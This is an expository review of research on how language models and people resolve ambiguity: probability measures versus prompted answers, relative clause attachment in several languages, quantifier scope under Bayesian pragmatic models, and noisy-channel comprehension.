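With $H_t = 0.5$ and $H_v = 1.5$, the result is −1, so the text is easier for the model. In every model, the probability of following the text fell as $\Delta H$ rose. The models differed in their balance point, the $\Delta H$ at which they followed the text half the time. The balance point was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be easier than the image for them to follow it half the time. It was around zero or higher for the LLaVA models.

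Zhang, Wang and colleagues then used a version of the logit lens to count how often the leading answer switched between the text's colour and the image's colour from layer to layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the answer switched 1.43 times on average when $\Delta H$ was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times when $\Delta H$ was further away. As a control, they used text that didn't contradict the image because it described a different object, such as a blue triangle. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this produced only 0.35 switches, so having a second colour in the text isn't enough to explain the effect.

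They describe the switching as internal hesitation and say it causes models to choose inconsistently near the balance point. A simpler explanation is that the two answers are nearly tied there. In their measurements, the difference between the two logits stays close to zero for many layers in these cases. Small changes from one layer to the next, or small errors in the lens, can then reverse the order without either answer gaining a clear lead. Counting only the switches in which one answer does gain a clear lead would help distinguish these explanations.

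## Attachment ambiguity: measured probabilities and prompted choices

In "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", the relative clause "who was on the balcony" attaches high if it describes the servant and low if it describes the actress. Both readings are still possible at the end of the sentence.

To measure which reading a model prefers without asking a question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of continuations such as "The servant had gone out there to smoke" and "The actress had gone out there to smoke". Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, uses this method and averages the log-probability over the tokens of each continuation:

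$$\Delta = \frac{\log P(y_H \mid x)}{k_H} - \frac{\log P(y_L \mid x)}{k_L}$$

Here $x$ is the ambiguous sentence, $y_H$ and $y_L$ are the continuations for high and low attachment, and $k_H$ and $k_L$ are their lengths in tokens. Without dividing by length, the longer continuation would usually score lower. A positive $\Delta$ counts as a preference for high attachment, but it may only reflect that the servant, as the victim, is the more likely topic of the next sentence.

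The other method is to ask the model "Who was on the balcony?" and offer "1. the servant" and "2. the actress" as answers. This also works with commercial models, most of which don't provide the probabilities required for the first method.

### Direct probabilities and three kinds of prompt

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) is the best-known comparison of the two approaches. It tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. None of the four tasks involved attachment. In the first, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items. In the second, they compared two possible last words for each of 395 sentences, such as "arrow" and "interview" for "The archer released the". In the last two, they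 judged 735 pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", one sentence at a time in one task and side by side in the other.

For the direct measure, Hu and Levy simply read off the probability of "arrow" after "The archer released the". They compared it with three metalinguistic prompts:

- a question about the most likely next word, followed by the unfinished sentence
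- an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", also followed by the unfinished sentence
- the unfinished sentence, then the question, then "Answer:", so that the model had to supply the word some distance after the sentence

The direct measure was nearly always at least as accurate as the prompts. The correlation between the two across items generally weakened as the prompt became less like the direct measure and as the task became less like predicting a word.

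Part of this decline is unsurprising. With the first prompt, the model still predicts a word right after "The archer released the", so the computation is much the same as without the question. When the model must answer "1" or "2", the token it predicts is unrelated to the words of the sentence. The scores could therefore diverge even if both depended on the same knowledge of English.

An exception was a preliminary test in Mandarin with one GPT-3.5 model, in which comparing sentence probabilities gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the side-by-side prompts gave it 80 per cent of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a bare Chinese sentence may have given a model optimised for English too little context.

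Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured the disagreement on a larger scale. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, 1,048 pairs of sentences and eight prompts. Both methods were fairly accurate, but their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25. Kappa is 0 when two methods agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each method picked the grammatical sentence 85 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5 per cent of the pairs, which gives a kappa of 0. A kappa of 0.25 would mean agreement on about 81 per cent.

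Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near twin, such as a copy trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage. However, they looked only at 294 pairs on which the models disagreed to some extent, and on those pairs the correlation between prompted answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A small advantage would have been hard to detect with such a weak correlation.

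### Task demands in small and large models

A child may fail a test of an ability they have because the question is confusing. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared measuring probabilities directly with using a metalinguistic prompt. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the models choose an answer with having them produce one.

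The harder format generally lowered performance more in smaller models. The interaction between size and format was significant in three of the four areas, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, the prompted grammar scores stayed close to chance at every size, so the gap didn't shrink. Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at ten stages of training and found that its direct word predictions levelled off early, while its answers to the prompt kept improving.

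A small model may have learned the relevant patterns of language but still fail to interpret the question or give the right kind of reply. For the balcony sentence, it might assign clearly higher probability to continuations about the actress but answer "1" or "2" almost at random. This mismatch would tell us little about how the model resolves attachment.

Song and colleagues found that models under 70 billion parameters were more accurate on the direct measure, while larger ones were more accurate when prompted. The newest test, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), covers 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It found that some models with only 12 to 31 billion parameters were also more accurate when prompted.

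Pasternak studied focus, the effect of stress on what a sentence means or when it is appropriate. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" isn't. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Schafer in which stress on a noun also influenced whether people attached a relative clause to it.

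The test had 282 pairs of sentences, with the stress shown in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked the models to choose between them, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment of each one. Comparing probabilities gave above-chance results in every model and better results than prompting in the smaller ones. But the three best results came from asking the models to choose: 95.3 and 91.7 per cent for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with two versions of the prompt, and 91.3 per cent for Qwen3.5 27B with one of them.

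Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce unrequested capitals or formatting tags, so both sentences in a pair are improbable as output and comparing them is noisy. In a forced choice, the model only has to process the odd formatting as input. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings, as in "$:#swam#:$". Accuracy fell on both measures, but more for direct probabilities, and the cases in which forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve. A direct probability therefore depends partly on how likely the model is to write in the style of the test.

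### Choosing "1" or "2" in six languages

In *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) studied attachment using 96 sets of sentences they wrote in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Each set has an ambiguous sentence, such as "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", and two versions in which general knowledge favours one noun. With "the son of the woman", the beard probably belongs to the son, and with "the daughter of the man", it probably belongs to the man.

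GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 received each sentence with a who-question and two numbered answers, and had to reply with only "1" or "2". In English, 65 native speakers answered the same kind of question. Both the people and the models preferred the nearer noun overall. The people chose high attachment for 26.8 per cent of the ambiguous sentences, GPT-4o for 19.7 per cent, Llama for 15.7 per cent and Claude for 15.4 per cent.

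Lee and colleagues conclude that the models generally keep this preference in other languages, whereas people tend to prefer high attachment in Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. However, the human preferences for those languages come from earlier studies with different sentences, and the choice of sentences strongly affects attachment. Karakaş cites work on Turkish in which people showed no stable preference once researchers had balanced the meanings of the nouns. Llama is also a larger exception than Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They mention its slight preference for high attachment in Russian, but its rate of high attachment in Spanish was also about 56 per cent, averaged over the three answer orders they used.

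In the English sentences with a clear bias, the models mostly followed general knowledge. When general knowledge favoured the nearer noun, the models gave the expected answer at least 95 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent for people. When it favoured the farther noun, the rates were 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 72.6 for Claude, 57.5 for Llama and 64.1 for people. Lee and colleagues call the models rigid and the people flexible. People may also have sometimes attached the clause to the nearer noun without considering how odd the result was.

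### Plausibility in Turkish

Karakaş used plausibility more subtly and obtained a very different result. In Turkish, the relative clause comes before both nouns, so the balcony example in Turkish word order would be "on the balcony standing actress's servant". The study used 40 ambiguous sentences in which both readings were possible but one was more plausible. In one of them, the person who ran away from reporters could be either a fashion model or the model's bodyguard, and the fashion model is more likely.

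Karakaş asked 86 native speakers to choose a noun under time pressure. They chose high attachment 65.2 per cent of the time when it was the more plausible reading and 26.3 per cent when it wasn't, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. For the language models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of continuations, with these results:

| | High attachment when more plausible | High attachment when less plausible | Shift in points |
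|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, adapted to Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 90% | −20 |

None of the three models' shifts was statistically significant. Qwen3 had only ten sentences per condition, so even a shift from three to seven choices of high attachment, about as large as the human one, would have given a p-value of about 0.18. Two of the models are also very small. When Karakaş analysed $\Delta$ itself for Qwen3, the reversal was significant (p = 0.027), with a difference of 5.74 nats. That is a factor of about 310 per token, which seems far too large to come from a subtle difference in plausibility. The particular words in the continuations probably contributed.

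The two attachment studies seem to disagree about whether models use plausibility. In the English data from Lee and colleagues, changing which noun was plausible moved the rate of high attachment by 53 to 73 points in the models and by 53 points in people. In Karakaş's Turkish study, it moved the models' rate by between −20 and +10 points. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues asked the models to choose, while Karakaş compared continuations. But the studies also differ in language, model size and the strength of the plausibility cue, so we can't tell how much the method mattered. Karakaş says the human and model tasks were parallel but not identical.

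### How the prompt changes the answer

Lee and colleagues asked every question with the answers in different orders, and say that the models generally responded consistently. Their detailed results show large effects in several cases. The table gives some of the rates of high attachment for the ambiguous sentences, rearranged by the position of the answer that means high attachment:

| Model and language | That answer is "1" | That answer is "2" |
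|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, English | 8.4% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Japanese | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o, Russian | 38.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1, Spanish | 49.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Korean | 55.2% | 22.9% |

In the last three rows, the majority choice depends on the order of the answers. In Korean, Llama chose high attachment for 53 of the 96 sentences, but for only 22 when the order changed. Order also mattered where general knowledge should have settled the question. When general knowledge favoured high attachment, Llama gave the expected answer in Korean 77.0 per cent of the time with that answer first and 47.9 per cent with it second.

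In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and language, the models chose high attachment more often when it was the second answer than when it was the first. This could be a preference for the second position or for the label "2", but the study can't separate them because the second answer always had that label. To test the label alone, researchers would have to keep the nouns in place and swap their numbers. Song and colleagues also cite evidence that the probabilities of the first answer token don't always match the answer that an instruction-tuned model writes out, so they added "My answer is" to the prompt before measuring the probabilities of "1" and "2".

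A small calculation shows how such a bias can produce a divergence. Suppose that the sentence gives the actress a lead of $m$ over the servant in log-odds, and that the model has a bias of $b$ towards the second answer. The actress's total lead is

$$m + b \text{ when she is second}, \qquad m - b \text{ when she is first.}$$

If $m$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1, the model answers "the actress" with a probability of 82 per cent in one order and 38 per cent in the other. Averaging the two log-odds cancels $b$ and leaves $m$. Song and colleagues use a correction of this kind, as does Pasternak. The correction is sensible for measuring a preference, but the bias still affects the answer a user gets by asking once. A model could have the same preference on both measures after the correction and still give an answer that fits the other reading.

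The best evidence on question wording comes from tasks other than attachment. In Hu and Levy's grammar tests, every model that was above chance became more accurate when it saw both sentences together instead of judging each one with "yes" or "no". A bias towards "yes" can also interfere with the yes-or-no format. Pasternak's two forced-choice prompts differed only slightly in their instructions and in whether the answer began with "My answer is", but in three of the models only one of the prompts did significantly better than the measured probabilities. "Who was on the balcony?" and "Was the servant on the balcony?" might likewise get answers that fit different readings of the balcony sentence.

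Preceding context can change a model's answer by supplying information. In Pasternak's test, removing the context while keeping the same candidate sentences lowered accuracy to chance or slightly above it, so the models had been using the context to choose. Irrelevant text can also have an effect, as the distractors did in Lepori and colleagues' experiments with ambiguous words.

There is less evidence on how context affects the reading of relative clauses. Lee and colleagues used single sentences and say that more context might have made the models behave more like people. They also cite Wijnholds and Moortgat's work on Dutch, in which BERT-based parsers did poorly with ambiguous relative clauses unless the researchers used priming to correct the parsers' bias.

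### Whether either measure has priority

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities correspond to its competence (its underlying knowledge of a language) and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance (its use of that knowledge under particular conditions). On this view, a prompt can hide or distort a preference that the probabilities reveal. The results for small models support this view, since these models often do badly on prompts about distinctions that are clear in their probabilities. Hu and Levy also quote an objection from Katzir, who argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that extra time or resources, which might help a person recover from a mistake, would not help a model.

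The results for larger models are harder to explain on this view. If prompts only added noise to the knowledge in the probabilities, prompted answers shouldn't be more accurate than the probabilities, but they were in the largest models that Song and colleagues tested and in some of Pasternak's. Pasternak proposes that neither measure has priority. In this proposal, sentence probabilities test something like production, prompts test something like comprehension, and a model might use different knowledge for each.

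This fits the newer results better, but it doesn't fully apply to attachment. When researchers compare the probabilities of two sentences, both sentences are output. When they compare continuations of the ambiguous balcony sentence, that sentence is input and only the continuation is output, so this direct measure also involves comprehension. The question "Who was on the balcony?" is about an event rather than a sentence, so it isn't strictly a metalinguistic prompt. The gap between the two measures could therefore be smaller for attachment than for grammar. Lee and colleagues collected only choices from their models, and Karakaş collected only continuation probabilities, so neither study can show whether it is.

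The studies of grammar and focus rank the measures by accuracy, which is impossible for a fully ambiguous sentence because it has no correct answer. Researchers could instead test both measures on clear versions of the same sentences, and trust a measure on the ambiguous version only if it gives the obvious reading for the clear ones. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) includes 10,880 sets of three sentences that would suit this test. The sentences in each set share a relative clause and continuation, but one is ambiguous and the other two strongly favour high or low attachment. If both measures passed this test in a large model and still favoured different nouns in the ambiguous sentence, it would be difficult to dismiss either result as an artefact of the method.

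## Quantifier scope and Bayesian models of interpretation

A preferred reading and an answer can differ without either being a mistake, even when both are measured soundly. Suppose someone says of two horses, "Every horse didn't jump over the fence." This can mean that none of them jumped or that not all of them did. The readings differ in scope, which is how much of the sentence a word like "every" or "not" applies to. Linguists call the "none" reading surface scope because "every" comes first in the sentence and also has the wider scope, so the sentence means that each horse didn't jump. They call the "not-all" reading inverse scope because "not" has the wider scope even though it comes later, so the sentence means that it isn't true that every horse jumped.

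Now suppose a listener gives the "not-all" reading a probability of 0.6 and the "none" reading 0.4, and somebody asks, "Did any horse jump?" If the speaker meant "not all", one horse may have jumped or neither, and the listener gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. If the speaker meant "none", the answer is almost certainly "no", but speakers can be wrong, so "yes" keeps a probability of 0.05. A listener who wants to be right should count both readings $r$, each in proportion to its probability:

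$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(\text{answer} \mid r)\,P(r)$$

The probability of "yes" is $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.35$, so the best answer is "no". The "none" reading supports "no", but the more probable "not-all" reading slightly favours "yes". A listener who settled on the more probable reading and answered from it would say "yes" and be wrong 65 per cent of the time.

The less probable "none" reading decides the answer because it puts "yes" 0.45 below an even chance, while the "not-all" reading puts it only 0.05 above. This can't happen when each reading allows only one answer. For "Who was on the balcony?", one reading gives the servant and the other the actress, so each answer is as probable as its reading. Averaging can therefore justify some divergences, but not when a model favours the actress internally and then names the servant.

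### The Rational Speech Act model

The probabilities in that example are arbitrary. In *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments*, Scontras and Pearl derive such probabilities from a Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener interprets a sentence by working out why a helpful speaker would have chosen it.

One Bayesian model of interpretation was built to explain why young children reject an ambiguous sentence that adults accept. In a common experiment, one of two horses jumps over a fence, a puppet says "Every horse didn't jump over the fence", and the child says whether the puppet is right. Adults accept the sentence 90 to 100 per cent of the time, and five-year-olds 10 to 20 per cent. Many researchers concluded that the children couldn't get the "not-all" reading (not every horse jumped), the only one that is true here.

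The model has three unknowns. The state $w$ is the number of horses that jumped (0, 1 or 2). The scope $i$ is surface or inverse. The question under discussion $q$ is the one the speaker and listener are trying to settle, which can be "How many jumped?", "Did all jump?" or "Did none jump?" The speaker's choice $u$ is either to say the ambiguous sentence or to say nothing.

The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who knows the intended scope and spreads probability evenly over the states in which the sentence is true:

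$$L_0(w \mid u,i) \propto [\![u]\!]^i(w)$$

The right-hand side is 1 if $u$ is true in state $w$ under scope $i$, and 0 if it is false. Silence counts as true in every state. The literal listener then adds up the states that give the same answer $x$ to the question:

$$L_0(x \mid u,i,q) = \sum_{w:\,q(w)=x} L_0(w \mid u,i)$$

The speaker knows the state and favours the option that is more likely to lead this listener to the correct answer:

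$$S_1(u \mid w,i,q) \propto L_0(q(w) \mid u,i,q)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the speaker prefers the better option, and Scontras and Pearl set it to 1. The pragmatic listener, who stands for a real person, hears only the sentence. This listener uses Bayes' rule to infer everything else at once:

$$L_1(w,i,q \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid w,i,q)\,P(w)\,P(i)\,P(q)$$

### Two horses

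Suppose each horse has an even chance of clearing the fence. The states 0, 1 and 2 then have prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose also that the two scopes are equally likely, as are the three questions.

Take a speaker who means "not all", wants to convey how many jumped, and has seen one horse jump. After the sentence, the literal listener gives that state a probability of 1/2, and after silence 1/3. The speaker therefore says the sentence with a probability of $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3} = 0.6$. The table gives this probability for every case:

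| Reading and question under discussion | Neither jumped | One jumped | Both jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None", how many? | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| "None", did all? | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "None", did none? | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not all", how many? | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Not all", did all? | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Not all", did none? | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The columns add up to 3.90, 2.23 and 0.43. Multiplying these sums by the priors and rescaling gives the pragmatic listener's probabilities, which are 0.44 that neither horse jumped, 0.51 that one did and 0.05 that both did. The listener assigns the "not-all" reading a probability of 0.62.

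Scontras and Pearl model the child's judgment by adding a second speaker, who has seen the state and favours whichever option, the sentence or silence, would lead the pragmatic listener to assign that state more probability. When one horse has jumped, the listener assigns that state a probability of 0.51 after the sentence and 0.50 after silence, so this speaker endorses the sentence about 51 per cent of the time.

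They then varied one prior at a time. When they raised each horse's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, endorsement rose from 0.29 to 0.80. Endorsement was 0.38 when the likely question was whether none of the horses had jumped and 0.63 when it was whether all had. Raising the prior probability of inverse scope from 0.1 to 0.9 increased endorsement only from 0.42 to 0.57. When the chance of success was high and the conversation was about whether all the horses jumped, endorsement was 0.91 even if inverse scope was very hard to access, and making it easier to access added only 0.002. A listener who expects both horses to succeed learns something useful from either reading, because each reading rules out that both succeeded.

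Scontras and Pearl conclude that context explains the children's answers better than access to a parse does. A child who says that the puppet is wrong may have the "not-all" reading and still find the sentence an odd thing to say. The experiments they review fit this conclusion, since children's acceptance rose from 15 to 60 per cent when the horses had first jumped over something else.

Adults can behave like the children. After one of two horses had jumped, they accepted "Two horses didn't jump over the fence" only 27.5 per cent of the time, but 92.5 per cent when the sentence began by saying that two horses had jumped over a rock. But parse access also matters here. When two of four horses had jumped, all the adults accepted the sentence without that opening, and the model reproduces this only if inverse scope is hard to access and "two" means exactly two. Scontras and Pearl chose the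 priors to match the results rather than measuring them, and they describe the work as an existence proof.

### When the parse and the conclusion differ

Chen and van Tiel point out in *Every ambiguity isn't syntactic in nature* that the parse in this model limits the listener's conclusion but doesn't determine it. Changing the priors in the two-horse example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the listener starts with a probability of 0.9 for surface scope and 0.9 for the conversation being about whether all the horses jumped, with everything else as before. After hearing the sentence, the listener gives the "none" parse a probability of 0.89, but gives 0.64 to one horse having jumped. If asked whether any horse jumped, this listener would say "yes", which contradicts the parse they strongly favour.

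The cause is the second row of the table. If only "Did all jump?" matters, "none did" and "one did" both amount to "no", so a speaker who has seen one horse jump can use the "none" reading to convey that answer, even though that reading is false. Scontras and Pearl note that other researchers first introduced the question under discussion into these models to handle non-literal language. It is an assumption that people use "Every horse didn't jump" this loosely, and without that assumption this particular divergence would disappear.

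Conversely, someone with the "not-all" parse can conclude that neither horse jumped without assuming that the speaker spoke loosely. "Not all jumped" is true when none did, and they may believe that horses rarely clear that fence. A "no" to "Did any horse jump?" is therefore poor evidence of the "none" parse, while a "yes" at least conflicts with it.

Chen and van Tiel tested the model against people's judgments, using inputs they also measured from people. They wrote 72 short stories that ended with sentences like "Every essay hasn't been graded", and recruited 45 participants for each of three experiments. The first group rated how likely it was that none, some but not all, or all of the essays had been graded. The second rated which question the story raised, and the third rated the same three outcomes after reading the final sentence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the third group's average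 ratings were 77 for "some but not all", 39 for "none" and 5 for "all".

The researchers then removed parts of the model and compared its predictions with these ratings:

| Version of the model | Average correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.67 |
| Without prior expectations about the outcome | 0.34 |
| Without the question under discussion | 0.65 |
| Surface scope only | 0.45 |
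| Inverse scope only | 0.70 |

Expectations about the world mattered most, and the version that allowed only inverse scope did best. Chen and van Tiel suggest that English speakers may always parse such sentences as "not all" and reach "none" through context. This suggestion goes beyond their results, because the difference between 0.70 and 0.67 is small, and syntax seemed to play a larger role when they let the speaker choose from additional sentences such as "No horse jumped". The model also treats the question under discussion as independent of expectations, but in their data it depended on them, so the effect of the question is difficult to isolate.

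*Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026), a newer study of sentences such as "Every vote doesn't count", supports the view that expectations matter. It finds that listeners tend to assume speakers mean whichever reading is more likely to be true.

### Treating a word as an error

In the horse example, the listener is sure of the words and unsure of their meaning. Readers may also doubt the words. A noisy-channel model treats the sentence on the page as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer intended:

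$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{perceived}) \propto P(\text{intended})\,P(\text{perceived} \mid \text{intended})$$

The first factor is how likely someone is to write the intended sentence, given the language and the world. The second is how likely that sentence is to turn into the perceived one through a slip or a misreading.

Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, applied this to the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers tested by Christianson and colleagues often answered as if the deer were both the object of "hunted" and the subject of "ran", which no grammatical parse allows. A reader who suspects a missing "it", as in the very similar sentence "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", can consistently answer "yes" both when asked whether the man hunted the deer and when asked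 whether the deer ran into the woods.

Some invented numbers show when assuming a missing word is better than revising the parse. Suppose a sentence has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the reader intact and a 1 per cent chance of losing one particular short word. The missing-word explanation is then more probable only if the longer sentence was, beforehand, more than 95 times as likely as the sentence as written. If it was 40 times as likely, the odds are 0.95 to 0.40 in favour of the sentence as written, which has a probability of 70 per cent. If it was 200 times as likely, the missing-word explanation has a probability of 68 per cent. In a carelessly typed text, where only 80 per cent of sentences are intact and the short word is missing 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 40 gives the missing-word explanation a probability of 71 per cent.

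A reader can favour the correct parse and still have good reason to answer "yes". Suppose the sentence as written has a probability of 70 per cent, and the reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an unspecified hunt was a deer hunt. The probability that the man hunted the deer is then $0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.58$.

To test the account, Levy wrote a small grammar, took 22 sentence sets from Christianson and colleagues, and listed the 100 most probable parses of each sentence when the words could contain errors. The probability of an error fell exponentially with the number of letters it changed. Parses in which the man hunted the deer were more common for the garden-path sentences than for the versions with a comma or with a pheasant as the object. Across nine noise levels, the comma version never had more of these parses than the garden-path version, and the pheasant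 version did only once. This matches the ranking in people's answers, but a count of parses among the top 100 doesn't predict how often people should say "yes".

Levy's account also offers another explanation for the eye-movement evidence from Slattery and colleagues, in which readers noticed that "himself" clashed with "David's mother". A reader who had mentally inserted "she" to stand for the mother would notice the same clash, so the result doesn't show that readers had parsed the sentence exactly as printed.

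The rule makes predictions about ordinary sentences too. *Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) reports experiments that Gibson ran with Bergen and Piantadosi and published in 2013. Participants read implausible sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?" A "yes" means they had restored the missing "to".

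When adding or removing one small word would make an implausible sentence plausible, people took the sentence literally 56.1 per cent of the time on average. They did so 93.4 per cent of the time when the change involved two words, as between "The ball kicked the girl" and "The ball was kicked by the girl", or moving part of the sentence. They were also more willing to assume that a word was missing than that one had been added by accident, giving literal answers in 46.0 per cent of cases when a word could be missing and 66.1 per cent when one could be extra. That makes sense, because a writer who adds a word by accident has to add that particular word.

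Gibson and his colleagues also changed the expected noise directly. When they put errors into half of the unrelated filler sentences, literal answers to the one-word cases fell from 56.1 to 42.7 per cent. When they added many more implausible sentences, making strange meanings normal, literal answers rose to 72.6 per cent. These two results are the best evidence for the rule, because the test sentences stayed the same while the answers changed as predicted. In a later experiment, the same speakers recorded implausible sentences with and without a foreign accent. For sentences like the one about the candle, the accent made listeners choose the plausible meaning about 20 per cent more often.

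Researchers still disagree about where these answers come from. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some think people make the error when they derive the sentence's meaning from its form. Others, including Bader and Meng, think people represent the meaning correctly and go wrong later, in processes specific to the task. Only the second view implies that people's answers differ from their readings. The noisy-channel rule by itself isn't enough to settle the dispute, because it specifies which conclusions are rational but not when people reach them.

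### Shallow and deep comprehension

A reader can also give a wrong answer by stopping too soon. Li and Futrell (2024), in *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, treat comprehension as a trade-off between accuracy and the amount of information that the reader has taken from the text. At time $t$, the probability of interpretation $w$ given input $x$ is

$$p_t(w \mid x) \propto p_0(w)\,e^{-\lambda_0 t\, d(w,x)}$$

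Here $p_0(w)$ is what the reader expected before seeing the input, $d(w,x)$ measures how far the interpretation is from the input, and $\lambda_0$ sets the speed. At $t = 0$, only expectation counts. The penalty on interpretations that don't match the input then grows over time until only the accurate one is left. Depth of processing is the distance in bits between $p_t$ and $p_0$, and this formula gives the smallest average mismatch for each depth.

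One of Li and Futrell's sentences reads "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", where most people would expect "anecdote". Suppose that "anecdote" is 1,000 times as probable as "antidote" in this context and differs from it by two letters. The odds in favour of "anecdote" are then $1000\,e^{-2\lambda_0 t}$. When $\lambda_0 t$ is 2, "anecdote" is favoured by about 18 to 1, and when it is 5, "antidote" is favoured by about 22 to 1. In their simulation, which used probabilities from GPT-2, the preferred word switched from "anecdote" to "antidote" at a depth of about 5 bits.

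The noisy-channel rule is a special case of this model. If $\lambda_0 t$ is 1 and $d(w,x)$ is $-\ln P(x \mid w)$, the formula becomes $p_0(w)P(x \mid w)$. The model also includes time, which explains why the preferred reading can change while the text stays the same. Li and Futrell define effort as the rate at which depth increases, and suppose that readers move on once effort falls below a threshold. For some inputs, effort peaks twice, with a dip in between. A reader who moves on during the dip keeps the shallow interpretation and may later answer from it.

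They compared the model's predictions with the reading times of 2,000 people on the three standard garden-path constructions. The model ranked the slowdowns correctly, with NP/Z the largest and NP/S the smallest, while the surprisal differences they calculated put NP/Z last. But a random ranking of three items has a one in six chance of being correct, and the possible interpretations in the simulation included only the matched sentences from the same set.

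The interpretations in this model are also strings of words. Both readings of "Every horse didn't jump" have the same words, so the model can't represent a reader who moves from "none" to "not all". The model uses GPT-2 only to supply expectations and doesn't describe what happens inside a transformer. It therefore gives no basis for comparing reading time with layers, even though Lepori and colleagues found that the sense of a word can settle in late layers.

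### Scope in language models

A language model can average over readings only if it gives more than one of them a substantial probability. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who scored pairs of logical formulas for telescope sentences, also tested scope. "Every cow saw a dog" can mean that there was exactly one dog, or it can allow for several. "A cow saw every dog" is ambiguous in the same way about the cow. The prompt showed the models how to write each component of the formulas but contained no example of the ambiguity itself. The researchers used 200 test sentences for each of five types of ambiguity.

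The main test was whether both correct formulas appeared among a model's five most probable outputs. Most models scored zero on most types of ambiguity, and the five outputs tended to be variants of one formula. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the two correct formulas directly, the models strongly favored one formula for both kinds of scope and for telescope sentences, giving it nearly all the probability. The split was closer to even for ambiguous pronouns and for sentences like "The man drank and ate or swam".

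An extreme split between the formulas may come from the task of writing them rather than from how a model reads the sentence. The two formulas for "Every cow saw a dog" begin with different words, "forall" and "exists", so a model that tends to write quantifiers in the order of the sentence would strongly favor the "forall" formula. Several models also couldn't write either formula correctly, and for those models the ratio between the two is weak evidence of a preferred reading. Most of the models were versions of Codegen, which has up to 16 billion parameters and is trained on code as well as text.

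In the second experiment, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put conflicting examples in the prompt, pairing some sentences of a given type with one formula and some with the other, and varied the proportions. Some models matched the proportions very well. This suggests that these models can spread their probability over two readings when the prompt shows both, even if they rarely do so without such examples.

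Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, measured scope preferences without formulas. They extended earlier work by Kamath and colleagues (2024) on English "every … a" sentences to the reverse order and to Chinese. For each of 60 sentences per language, they wrote one story that fits surface scope and one that fits inverse scope, then measured the sentence's surprisal after each story. The seven models were small or old, ranging from an 82-million-parameter GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

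In English, the original Llama's mean surprisal for sentences like "Every child climbed a tree" was lower after surface-scope stories (3.1) than after inverse-scope stories (3.4). The pattern reversed for sentences like "A child climbed every tree", with 4.4 after surface-scope stories and 4.0 after inverse-scope stories. The English GPT-2 models showed the same pattern. People prefer surface scope for both kinds of sentence, and by a wider margin for the second.

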